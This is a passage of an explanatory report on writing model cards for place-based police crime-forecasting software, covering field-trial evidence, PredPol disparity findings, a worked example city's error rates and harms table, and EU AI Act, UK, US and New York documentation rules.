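The trial was too small to rule out a benefit. It had only six districts, and officers' hours on the programme fell by more than 60% before the end. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics. In the first four months, property crime in two districts under one command was 35% lower than in their comparison districts, but the reduction did not last. That command put in nearly twice as many officer hours per district as the other command and picked officers for their skills. Its officers also questioned neighbours after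 each crime in a marked block. RAND could not determine whether any of this caused the drop.

The newer Philadelphia trial, which ran in 2015 and 2016, tested different ways of responding to a forecast. Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. HunchLab, the forecasting software, flagged three squares per district for each eight-hour shift. In the first group, officers heard about the flagged squares at roll call. Two other groups also had a dedicated car for the squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The last group policed as usual, without access to the software. The researchers counted crimes in the flagged squares and the ones next to them.

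During the three months devoted to property crime, the marked cars reduced the expected number of crimes in these areas by 31%, and by 40% in the eight hours after the cars left. None of the other responses produced a meaningful reduction, and some of the results for violent crime pointed to an increase. But the equivalent areas in the five districts without the software had only 68 property crimes in three months, so a 31% reduction there would have meant about 21 fewer. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge that such small areas made it hard to detect effects reliably, and doubt the reductions were big enough to affect crime across a district.

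The result suggests that parking a marked car works better than telling officers where to look. It is weaker evidence of the software's value, because no group sent marked cars to squares chosen from an ordinary crime map. HunchLab's areas covered 6.8% of the land and contained 13.9% of property crimes, about twice the share expected in random areas of the same total size. The trial handicapped the software, though, by requiring it to choose three squares even in quiet districts and to vary them so that officers would not get bored.

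Strong evidence on place-based forecasting is scarce. The R Street Institute, a think tank, cites a 2024 review of 161 studies, of which only six were randomised field tests that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. The institute adds that the benefit of an algorithm is hard to separate from the benefit of sending officers to high-crime places, which police can do with a good map. Ferguson recommended to the National Academies workshop that police should not adopt such forecasts until someone has tested them in the real world, for specific crimes in a particular jurisdiction. By that standard, a vendor could not rely on a trial in Los Angeles to fill in the model card for Shreveport.

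### The entry for the example city

The developer tested the model on all 17.5 million cell-hours of 2025. Police recorded a crime in one in every thousand cell-hours. No officer saw the forecasts that year, so patrols based on them could not have affected the results.

The model flags a cell-hour if the chance of a recorded crime is above 0.4%, after correction for downsampling in training. On an average day it flags 2,428 cell-hours and catches 30 of the 48 that have a recorded crime (62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 64%). One flag in 81 is right. With the same number of flags, a simple map based on three years of recorded crime by cell and hour of the day catches 26.

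| | Southern half | Northern half |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes a day | 40 | 8 |
| True positive rate (95% interval) | 62.5% (61% to 64%) | 62.5% (60% to 65%) |
| Precision | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 1.7% |

The developer chose to equalise the true positive rate and precision between the north and the south. As a result, the model wrongly flags the average southern cell five times as often as the average northern one. None of these figures include unreported crimes.

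Nobody has tested whether patrols in flagged cells reduce crime in this city, or whether they reduce it more than patrols based on the simple map. The department should not cite this model as a proven way to reduce crime.

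## Ethical risks: who may be harmed, how, and what was done about it

The part of the model card on ethical considerations should describe what can happen to people when police act on a forecast, and what can happen to people whom the patrols pass by. Mitchell and colleagues suggest five questions for it. For a police forecasting model, the answers might begin like this:

- Does the model use sensitive data? The example model has no data on race or income, but it has the addresses of crime victims, and anyone who knows the city can guess who lives in a cell from its location.
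- Does it inform decisions about matters central to human life? Yes, because it affects whom the police protect and whom they may stop.
- What did the developer do to reduce the risks? The answer should separate measures already in force from advice that the police may ignore.
- What are the risks and harms? The developer should identify who might suffer, how likely this is and how badly. If it cannot tell, it should disclose that it considered the harm and that the answer remains unknown.
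- Are any uses especially fraught? One customer had PredPol's software forecast protests in Bahrain, according to The Markup.

The two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" are poor examples for this section because neither names anyone the model might harm. The smile detector's ethics entry notes only that the pictures show celebrities and that nobody inferred anything new about them. The toxicity classifier's entry lists five values, including inclusivity and privacy, and explains that the model does not use a commenter's history, for privacy reasons.

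For each harm, the developer should state who may bear it, how it would happen, how likely and how large it is, what anyone has done about it, and what remains unknown. A warning that "the model may affect minority communities" is too vague to be proven false. Suppose the developer instead warns that residents of the 50 most-flagged cells may face more street stops, gives last year's rate of 3 stops per 100 patrol hours, and names the auditor who will publish the next figure. A year later, residents can use that figure to check whether the rate rose.

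### What added police attention can do

In February 2019 a Los Angeles officer stopped a man for smoking in a no-smoking area near a train station. The officer found a warrant for an unpaid fare-evasion fine, and the man spent the night in jail. PredPol had forecast crime for that place and time. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) describes this case and another in Elgin, Illinois, where police arrested a man for trespassing and possessing a gun at a housing complex. He had come to bring his girlfriend money for their three children. The city requires leases to allow eviction when a tenant's guest is involved in crime, and his girlfriend said the family lost their home because of his arrest.

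Elgin's deputy chief said the forecast had not led to the arrest, and the Los Angeles police did not answer the question. The cases therefore show how a minor offence can lead to jail or eviction once an officer is there, but not that the software sent the officer.

Repeated contact with the police can also harm people over time. A 2019 study cited by The Markup found that a New York programme that sent extra police to crime hot spots made Black boys from those neighbourhoods do worse at school. Another study from that year found that the more often police stopped boys, the more likely they were to report delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later. If the stops caused this, patrols meant to reduce crime could increase it.

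*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best available estimate of the effect of a flag itself. It studies an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people, where PredPol's software flagged the 24 highest-scoring squares in each district every shift. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the forecast, which changed the list of squares. The software kept calculating the old list, but officers no longer received it. Jabri could therefore compare squares on the old list before the change, when officers saw it, with squares on that list afterwards, when they did not.

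Jabri estimates 2.9 fewer serious crimes, a reduction of about 30%, for every thousand squares that officers were told to patrol for a shift. Jabri also estimates about 0.8 more traffic incidents, although the evidence for that increase is weak. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people, and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents seem to have risen. The patrols may have both prevented crime and widened racial disparities in arrests.

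These estimates are uncertain. The reduction in crime could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 60%. Jabri also had no records of where officers went. Reports of gunfire rose in the flagged squares, and Jabri inferred from this that officers had followed the map.

### What people lose when patrols go elsewhere

People who need the police and do not get them suffer the opposite harm. For a year, Pittsburgh officers made extra visits to 36 small areas at a time, covering about 0.5% of the city. The researchers split each police zone in half and alternated the visits between the halves every week. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* reports that areas with the extra visits had 25% less serious violent crime than comparable areas without them, and 40% fewer non-white victims. The researchers found no evidence that the visits led to excessive arrests of minority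 residents.

The Pittsburgh result is encouraging, but the 25% amounts to just 24 crimes. Only foot patrols had a clear effect there, whereas marked cars did best against property crime in Philadelphia. The evidence from PredPol's customers is weaker still. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that after Atlanta tried the software in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose in zones without it. But more rigorous tests of forecasting found smaller benefits.

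Many residents of heavily policed areas do not want the police to leave, but they may still object to officers searching their children. *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, by Purves, Davis and Gilbert, cites a 2020 Gallup poll in which 61% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, and 19% wanted them to spend more.

A forecasting model can leave people with less police protection in two ways. It can miss crime in districts where few victims report it, as Akpinar and colleagues found in a Bogotá simulation. It can also direct patrols to places where they deter few people. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that poor people may respond less to the threat of arrest because they have fewer alternatives to crime. If moving a patrol from a rich district to a poor one prevents two crimes in the poor district but allows three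 in the rich one, total crime rises even though the forecast was correct.

### Which neighbourhoods PredPol flagged

Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo examined 5.9 million PredPol forecasts made for 38 American police forces and sheriffs' offices between February 2018 and January 2021. They matched each forecast to a census block group, an area with about 1,600 residents on average. For each jurisdiction, they compared the residents of the 5% of block groups with the most forecasts to those of the jurisdiction as a whole.

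| Group | Jurisdictions, of 38, where its share was higher in the most-flagged areas |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| Asian residents | 13 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households with an income below $45,000 | 27 |
| Households with an income above $200,000 | 8 |

The results for white residents and household income are striking, but the result for Latino residents, 21 out of 38, is close to what chance alone might produce. Across all block groups, the link between race and the number of forecasts was fairly weak in the typical jurisdiction. But block groups are much bigger than PredPol's squares, so this comparison can miss differences between streets. The reporters looked more closely at 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In about two-thirds of them, the most-flagged blocks had a higher share of Black or Latino residents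 than the typical block.

The most extreme figures were for public housing. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast an assault at one apartment complex 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol replied that the Jacksonville police had set up too many shifts and received duplicate forecasts. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern, partly because many forecasts there were for shopping-centre car parks and main roads in affluent areas.

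PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said, for example, that it included test forecasts made after customers had left, but the reporters had already removed these. His main argument was that the software has no demographic data, so an area gets more forecasts only if its residents report more crime. The Markup countered that, according to federal surveys, white and better-off victims of violent crime are less likely to call the police. Both points may be true. The reporters did not compare the forecasts with an independent measure of crime, so their analysis cannot show how much of the difference in forecasts reflects a greater need for protection.

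It also measures forecasts rather than patrols. According to Plainfield's records, officers responded to fewer than 2% of forecasts, but those records may be incomplete. Arrests did not closely track forecasts in the departments that released arrest data.

PredPol's founders had found a similar disparity themselves. In 2018 they published a simulation of Indianapolis in which Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They also devised a version of the algorithm that spread patrols more evenly but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, because MacDonald thought it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". The company also did not send the study to its customers, saying it was independent academic work.

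An ethics entry should contain this kind of information: the size of the disparity, the remedy the developer considered, how much it would have reduced accuracy, and why the developer rejected it. A police chief who read it could have agreed with MacDonald or asked for the version with the remedy.

### Which mitigations work

*A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins, 2023) pairs each risk of patrol management tools with measures that a developer or police force could take. Purves and Jenkins regard preventing crime and disorder as the core goal of policing, and add that police must act competently and proportionately, enforce the law equally and keep the public's trust. They drew on a workshop whose participants included a ShotSpotter executive, a police captain and advocates of police reform. A developer can use their recommendations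 as a checklist, but should also disclose how well each measure works.

PredPol has long maintained that its software cannot violate civil rights because it ignores demographic information. The criminologist Ugwudike calls this belief the "bias elimination fallacy", because crime records can carry the effects of racial bias into the forecasts. Even without such bias, housing segregation is enough to produce a disparity. Suppose the two halves of the example city have equal populations, and minority residents make up 60% of the southern half and 10% of the northern half. About 86% of minority residents then live in the south, compared with 31% of other residents. The model wrongly flags the average southern cell for 120 minutes a day and the average northern cell for 24. On average, a minority resident's home cell is therefore wrongly flagged for 106 minutes a day, compared with 54 minutes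 for other residents.

Purves and Jenkins advise developers to look for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for race, and to remove them where the loss of accuracy is acceptable. The main proxy in this model is location, which the developer cannot remove because it is also what the model forecasts. The developer can still measure the disparity and publish it.

**Limiting offence types.** Purves and Jenkins recommend forecasting only crimes that a patrol can deter, and avoiding those that officers mostly discover themselves. PredPol gave its customers similar advice, but four of them forecast drug crimes anyway. One of the four, Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 such forecasts, and its police chief did not recall any instructions against them. A limit protects residents much better if the software rejects records of the excluded offences.

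According to research that Purves and Jenkins cite, a patrol's deterrent effect grows for the first 10 to 15 minutes and then levels off, so police can cap visits at 15 minutes with little loss. They also suggest giving places that officers have just visited a penalty that fades with time. Suppose cell A has a 1.2% chance of a recorded crime and cell B has a 0.9% chance. A visit to A subtracts 0.6 percentage points from its score, and this penalty halves every day. A's score drops to 0.6%, below B's, then rises to 0.9% after one day and 1.05% after two. Too large a penalty would leave A's residents with less protection than the forecast justifies.

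Officers can get around a cap if the software lets them add flags by hand. An officer could keep an apartment block permanently flagged to harass its tenants. Purves and Jenkins suggest requiring a senior officer's approval for these flags and monitoring where they accumulate.

Pittsburgh chose a gentler response to forecasts. Its policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and a study there found no sign of excessive minority arrests. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, officers were supposed to patrol the forecast squares as they normally would, and the study found wider racial disparities. The cities and methods differ too much to attribute the different findings to the instructions alone, but they are consistent with Renée Cummings's argument at the National Academies workshop that the risk depends on what police do with a forecast.

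Purves and Jenkins discuss a demanding test of fairness that supports the same conclusion. It requires the police to be able to justify the system to each person it burdens by naming a benefit to that person that outweighs the burden. A short visit from a marked car could pass this test, but a night in jail over a fare-evasion fine probably could not.

**Consulting residents.** Local advocates in at least six cities told The Markup that they had not known their police used PredPol. One was a pastor in Haverhill, Massachusetts, who had chaired the city's task force on diversity and inclusion. Consultation will not always produce agreement, since a police chief may serve communities that want different things. The card should therefore record the number of meetings, what residents asked for, and which requests the police refused.

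### Whether describing the risks makes the system look acceptable

A developer can describe every harm honestly in a model card and still treat deployment as settled. The card's format encourages this because it has an entry for mitigations but none for deciding against the system. Mitchell and colleagues assume that a review has already weighed benefits against risks. Purves and Jenkins note that an evaluation would naturally start with whether such technology benefits society, but they set that question aside because police have used the technology for over a decade. They do not rule out a moratorium, and they say adopting such a tool may be unethical if the police and the developer cannot meet their standards.

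Some critics reject police forecasting altogether. In 2020, more than 1,400 mathematicians signed a letter that urged colleagues not to collaborate with the police on research and singled out PredPol. People who hold that view may think a careful ethics entry in a model card just helps to sell the model.

Opponents of a forecasting system need evidence, and a model card can provide it. The Markup's reporters could analyse PredPol's forecasts only because the company had left them on an unsecured server, and most police forces refused requests for related records. If the card had included the Indianapolis figures, residents could have cited them before their city signed a contract. But *Evidence of What, for Whom?* describes widespread disagreement about how to respond to findings of bias in such algorithms. Of the 38 agencies in The Markup's analysis, only Elgin's police expressed concern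 about the disparities.

The reply succeeds only if the card contains figures that could count against the system. The card should also state what the police would do without the model and which results would lead the developer to recommend ending its use.

Some cities have banned or dropped the technology. Purves and colleagues report that Santa Cruz was the first US city to ban it, and that Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban both it and biometric surveillance. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its budget, though its police had listed "enhancing data-driven policing" as their top activity for reducing crime in 2019–2021. Under a ban, police still have to decide where to patrol, and officers' choices can be biased too. At the National Academies workshop, Joh therefore wanted police to compare a model with the alternatives, including traditional human judgement.

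No one in the closing discussion there called for a ban, but speakers disagreed about how cautious to be. Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago thought dismissing data-driven policing would waste an opportunity and wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to evaluate the algorithms. Andrea Headley warned that going ahead without residents could damage their trust in government as a whole, and mentioned mental health care and affordable housing as other ways to reduce violence. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, suggested weighing any requirement for testing against the urgency of public safety. Ferguson thought the problem was how police respond to risky places, not the identification of those places. Still, in his slides for the National Academies, he opposed using place-based forecasts without democratic approval, clear rules set in advance and audits.

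### The entry for the example city

The model uses the addresses of crime victims, which the department keeps confidential, but no data on race, income or named people. The forecasts affect residents' safety and liberty. Especially fraught uses would include justifying a police stop, forecasting drug offences and forecasting protests. The software rejects drug and public-order records, and the contract forbids all three uses.

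| | Needless stops and arrests | Too little protection | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it | People in the southern half, where 60% of residents belong to ethnic minorities (10% in the north) | Crime victims in the harbour district | Young people in the most-flagged cells |
| By what path | A false flag brings an officer, who stops someone or finds a minor offence | Victims there report 41% of crimes (58% across the city), so the model flags too few cells | Repeated visits make residents feel like suspects |
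| How likely | Unknown; false flags cover the average minority resident's cell for 106 minutes a day (54 for other residents) | Very likely | Unknown |
| How large | From a few minutes' delay to arrest or eviction | At the city's average reporting rate, the district would have about 40% more recorded crime | Unknown; studies elsewhere link frequent police contact to worse results at school |
| What was done | Officers may not use a forecast to justify a stop; visits last at most 15 minutes, three times a day per cell | The department keeps patrol hours there at the 2025 level or higher | Only marked cars respond to flags; the department surveys residents every year |
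| What remains unknown | Whether stops will increase | Which cells the model misses | Whether residents will call the police less |

The developer considered dividing the flags equally between the two halves of the city. The model would then have predicted 26 recorded crimes a day instead of 30, no more than the simple map, so the developer decided against it.

At four public meetings, residents asked for better street lighting, no unmarked cars and publication of the daily map. The department agreed to the first two requests but refused to publish the daily map. Without the model, the department would plan patrols from the simple map.

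The developer will recommend ending the programme if officers make over 10% more stops per patrol hour when a cell is flagged than when it is not. It will do the same if, after 12 months, no field trial has shown that patrols of flagged cells reduce crime more than patrols based on the simple map.

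## What developers and police forces publish, and what the law requires

Developers seldom publish results that could count against their models, even on platforms where model cards are common. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, where the cards are public. *What's documented in AI?* examined the 74,970 models there in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, or 42.8% (the paper's text gives 44.2%). Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Only about one model in 15 therefore had a card with an evaluation section.

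Even that is an overestimate, because a program identified the sections by keyword and could count a single vague sentence as one. Most of the results were averages over a whole test set, with no breakdown by group. Only 8.1% of the sections on intended use described any improper use. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, but more than half had no evaluation section.

### Cards in 2025 and 2026

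Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found nearly 2.7 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026, about 36 times the 2022 count. Popular models now almost always have a card. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, took the top 1,000 models by likes and downloads and found cards for 993.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied model cards for the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models, general-purpose models whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. All but two had a card, and 75% of the models had some safety information. Much of this was warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested the model or when it had failed. Only 183 of the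 500 models had cards containing any of the study's keywords for harmful bias.

Popular models tend to have longer cards, but those cards may not contain more safety information. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 models with the least popular 80% and found that the popular ones had longer cards. Chae and colleagues found no link between downloads and the amount of safety information. These findings can both be true, because every model in the second study was already among the 500 most downloaded, and a long card may consist mostly of instructions and code examples. A developer who wants more users may have a reason to write more, but not necessarily about risks.

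In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with what ethicists and regulators want from them, using 43 requirements drawn from 26 guidelines on AI ethics and other documents. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models that were trending in early 2025. All ten described the data and results. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the trending ones did. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate after release, which is a serious gap for a police forecast because patrols change the records it learns from. Puhlfürß and colleagues also found that developers neglected fairness, explainability and users' control over the model. The sample is small, but it consists of praised cards and cards for popular models, so the average card is probably worse.

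### Why the difficult entries stay empty

The usual explanation is the effort of writing a card, which Toma and colleagues describe as time-consuming, mentally demanding and often a low priority. But writing a card need not take long. *What's documented in AI?* reports that one of its researchers wrote 42 detailed cards for an experiment on downloads, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Software can also do much of the work. Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 models from their files and research papers, and 54% of the cards contained no factual errors. The generated text differed most from the human-written originals in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

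Finding out what to write in a model card takes more work than writing it. In the example city, the developer needed a year of records that no forecast had influenced, a survey of crime victims and location logs from patrol cars. A newer language model could write a better card than the one in that experiment, but the card still couldn't include a false positive rate that nobody has measured. In 2022, only 639 cards covered environmental impact, and in 542 of them model-building software had apparently filled in the section automatically, with no work by the developer.

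Legal exposure is another reason developers leave figures out. If a developer publishes a false positive rate that is five times higher in one half of a city than in the other, a resident's lawyer can quote it in court without first having to obtain it. A customer might also sue if a published figure turned out to be wrong. It is hard to establish how often this fear stops developers from publishing, since a company that leaves out a figure for legal reasons is unlikely to say so. Withholding a figure is also risky, because a developer who knew of a disparity and hid it may look worse at trial than one who disclosed it.

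Companies also cite trade secrets. This is a fair reason to withhold source code, trained parameters or an unusual way of combining data, which a competitor could copy, but a poor one to withhold error rates, because nobody can rebuild the example model from the fact that one flag in 81 is correct. The company may lose sales if customers learn this figure, but that is a reason to disclose it, since Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to compete on such figures.

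The lack of a reviewer probably matters most. An academic journal can reject a paper with no results, but Hugging Face leaves the sections on bias, risks and limitations optional. Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety information depended mainly on which company made the model. Cards from Meta and Google used more safety keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. All three companies can afford to write documentation, so their internal rules and habits may explain the difference. Keyword counts are a crude measure, though, because a card can mention bias many times without reporting a test for it.

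### Police forecasting products

The published research and reporting on PredPol, HunchLab and CivicScape describes no public model card for any of them. A vendor may have given one to its customers privately. The figures from Hugging Face are a poor guide to this market, because vendors usually run the software on their own servers and sell access to the forecasts, so the public has no model to download.

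CivicScape came closest to publishing a model card when it released its code and notebooks in 2017, but it did not publish test results or list out-of-scope uses. PredPol's founders described its algorithm in academic papers, but the public learned only from reporters how its forecasts performed in Plainfield. A police force could have published its own account of the software, but it would have needed the vendor's test results or the means to run its own tests.

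### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires documentation for others that it classes as high-risk. Both the bans and the documentation requirements cover crime prediction, but mainly predictions about individual people.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans assessments of whether an individual will offend that rely solely on profiling or personality, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Place-based forecasts fall outside the ban unless someone uses the location data to profile a person, according to the law firm Freshfields. The ban is therefore narrower than its common description as a ban on predictive policing.

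Chicago's Strategic Subjects List would be hard to classify under the act. Its first version predicted who would be killed, which the act treats as high-risk but does not ban. Later versions also predicted who would shoot someone, which could fall under the ban. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. An arrest is a verifiable fact, but an old arrest for a different offense is weak evidence that a person will commit a shooting.

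The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of official guidance, places forecasts of "locations and timeframes of likely crimes" outside the list if they do not refer to identifiable people. Software that gives neighbourhoods a crime score is also outside the list if it does not profile individuals. The act's high-risk disclosure requirements would therefore not apply to the example model, even though its false flags cover the average minority resident's home for almost twice as long as other residents' homes.

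This reading comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. Guidelines do not bind judges, so a court could disagree. But the reading follows the wording of the list, which refers to the risk of a "natural person" offending or becoming a victim.

The classification depends on what the developer intends the system for, so the intended-use entry can have legal consequences. If a police force combined the example model's map with a database of named offenders to predict who will commit the next burglary, the force would turn the model into a high-risk system and take on the developer's duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, the original developer must then give the force technical documentation and information about known failures, unless it clearly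 specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A developer that rules out such a change in the model card can therefore warn police against a dangerous use and also avoid having to explain the model to a force that ignores the warning.

The amendments also allow developers of systems outside the high-risk list to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They specifically mention systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the feedback loop in police forecasting. The developer of a place-based model may therefore use such data to measure disparities, subject to strict safeguards, but this provision does not require the developer to measure them.

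### Who sees the documentation for a high-risk system

Suppose a company sells software that scores young suspects in custody for their risk of reoffending. Such software is on the high-risk list, so the company must prepare information for three audiences.

Regulators can see the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Its minimum contents, listed in Annex IV, go well beyond a two-page model card and include the system's purpose and design, the origin of the training data, the tests and their results, and foreseeable risks. CivicScape would probably have qualified to provide this documentation in a simplified form, which the original act allowed for small and medium-sized companies and the 2026 amendments extended to somewhat larger ones.

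Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the police force receives instructions for use, the nearest legal equivalent of a model card. They must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable misuse that could create risks, how staff should oversee it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The act does not require the force to publish them.

The public can consult an EU database of high-risk systems, but law enforcement entries go into a "secure non-public section", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49*. The text of the act on Springlex allows only the Commission and designated national authorities, usually data protection regulators, to open that section. A resident therefore cannot use the database to find out whether the local police have such a system.

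The hidden entries are also shorter. Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* reprints the full list of fields. A police system's entry gives the developer's name, the product's name and purpose, whether it is still in use, and in which countries. It omits the description of data and operating logic required for other high-risk systems. The police force's own entry omits the summaries of its assessments of privacy and fundamental rights. Regulators have to request the omitted information.

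Normally, no independent body checks the documentation before the software goes on sale. On this part of the high-risk list, outside certification bodies assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition. The developer of a reoffending score assesses its own compliance, and a regulator can investigate later. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can also obtain documents through the regulator, so residents who know enough to complain have an indirect way to get the documentation examined.

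### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems. The dates that matter for police are now:

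- 2 February 2025: the ban on some person-based forecasts took effect.
- 2 December 2027: the duties on documentation, instructions and risk management start for the listed police uses.
- 2 August 2030: systems for public authorities that were already on the market in December 2027 must comply.

The last date creates a long grace period. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a product before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. For products intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. A police force could therefore buy a person-based tool in 2029 and wait more than a year before the law requires the company to provide instructions.

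The starting date for registration is less clear. The amendments postpone the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in the fifth. Enforcing registration would make little sense before the first section applies, because that section defines which systems are high-risk. Registration will therefore probably start in practice in December 2027.

### Britain, Washington and New York

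The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. An organisation that follows the standard publishes a record with a short plain-language summary and a longer technical part, which covers the tool's data, its performance, the role of human staff, and the risks and their mitigations. The record is similar to a model card but also covers the procedures around the model.

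The standard is not mandatory for local police forces, which decide where officers patrol. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments, including the Home Office, would have to use it, and later extended the requirement to some other national bodies. A House of Lords committee had recommended in 2022 that participation be mandatory for algorithms used to apply the law, but the government did not agree. Forces can still volunteer, and Hampshire and Thames Valley police published a record for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse. The requirement is government policy rather than legislation, and organisations may omit information that they could refuse to release under freedom of information law.

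In the United States, a 2022 law requires federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI, as the Department of Justice notes in its 2024 report. A 2024 White House memorandum also required impact assessments, real-world tests and independent evaluation. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in 2025 but kept the inventories. The public can learn from an inventory that a system exists and roughly what it does, which is more than the EU's hidden register provides. But an entry is much shorter than a model card, and agencies can leave out sensitive law enforcement information. The law also applies only to federal agencies, so it covers the US Border Patrol's parent department but not the police in Los Angeles or Camden.

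City laws can fill that gap. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, passed in 2020, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. They must post a draft at least 90 days before using a new technology, and the public has 45 days to comment. The policy must describe the technology's capabilities, the rules for its use, who outside the department can see the data, and any potentially unequal effects on protected groups. An inspector general audits whether the police follow their policies.

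The New York law has weaknesses as a template for regulating forecasting software. It defines surveillance technology as equipment or software that handles audio, video, location, biometric or similar information, and it is debatable whether this includes a model trained on the addresses of past burglaries. As passed in 2020, the law also does not require policies to disclose error rates. The city council cannot use this law to reject a technology.

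### The duties side by side

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it | Who checks | What police can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed person-based systems | Technical documentation, instructions and a register entry | Regulators; the police force receives the instructions | The developer first; a regulator may investigate | All three |
| EU AI Act, place-based forecasts | No high-risk documentation | Nobody | Nobody | Everything, as far as this act is concerned |
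| UK recording standard | A record of purpose, data, performance, oversight and risks | The public | The government team that publishes the records | Everything at local forces, which need not take part |
| US federal inventories | A list of AI uses with short descriptions | The public | The agency itself, under White House guidance | Sensitive law enforcement information; everything at city forces |
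| New York City's 2020 act | Capabilities, rules of use, data sharing and unequal effects | The public | The inspector general | Error rates |

None of these rules would make a city's police publish the false positive rate of a place-based forecast. The British standard comes closest in content, and New York's law in its power over a local force. A city that wanted both could copy the technical part of the British record into a law like New York's and define the technology broadly enough to include forecasts. It could also make publication a condition of the contract, without waiting for legislation.

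### The police case for secrecy

Police have good reasons to keep some information secret. A burglar who had tonight's map could target the squares that aren't flagged. Old maps can also help burglars if the list of flagged squares changes slowly, as it did in Los Angeles. The records used to make the forecasts contain victims' addresses. Vendors may also refuse to sell to a force that cannot protect their code.

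These reasons justify withholding the map, the victims' records and the code, but not the rest of the model card. A burglar gains almost nothing from learning that one flag in 81 is correct, or that the developer left out drug offences. He could infer from the higher rate of false flags in the southern half of the example city that patrols are more common there, but he could also see that from the street, since police send marked cars so that people will notice them.

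The most awkward disclosure is the low reporting rate in the harbour district, because burglars could infer from it that the model probably assigns too few patrols there. But local burglars may already know that victims in the area rarely call the police. Residents and the council members who set the police budget don't have this information, and residents could use it to ask for more protection. The department can reduce the risk by keeping up patrol hours in the district, as it has agreed to do.

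Secrecy about whether a system exists is harder to defend. If police use a device to intercept phone calls, suspects who learn about it may change how they communicate. Police have no comparable need to conceal a forecasting model that sends a marked car to a street corner. The EU's hidden register applies the same secrecy to a domestic violence risk score as to a tool that singles out suspects in an investigation.

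The example city's department could publish the whole model card, including the results by area, and give its outside auditor the code, the daily maps and the stop records under a confidentiality agreement. The department has refused to publish the daily map, but it could release old maps once they no longer help burglars. If its list of flagged cells changes as slowly as the one in Los Angeles, the delay should be closer to a year than a month.

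## Whether readers of model cards decide differently

Suppose the example city's department did publish its whole card. Five things would have to happen before the card changed how anyone used the model:

1. Someone finds the card before making a decision, such as a procurement officer comparing bids.
2. That person reads as far as the figure that matters.
3. They understand it. "One flag in 81 is correct" is easy to follow, but some readers will take "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 95% of flags are correct.
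4. They believe it, even if a salesperson has quoted them 95% accuracy.
5. They have the power to reject the bid, raise the threshold or change the patrol rules, and they use it.

If each of the five steps succeeded in 70% of police forces, independently of the others, the card would change how the model is used in about 17% of forces (0.7⁵). The 70% is invented, but the example shows how a card could do fairly well at every step and still have little effect. Experiments tend to test one or two steps at a time, usually on people with no connection to policing.

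### The download experiment

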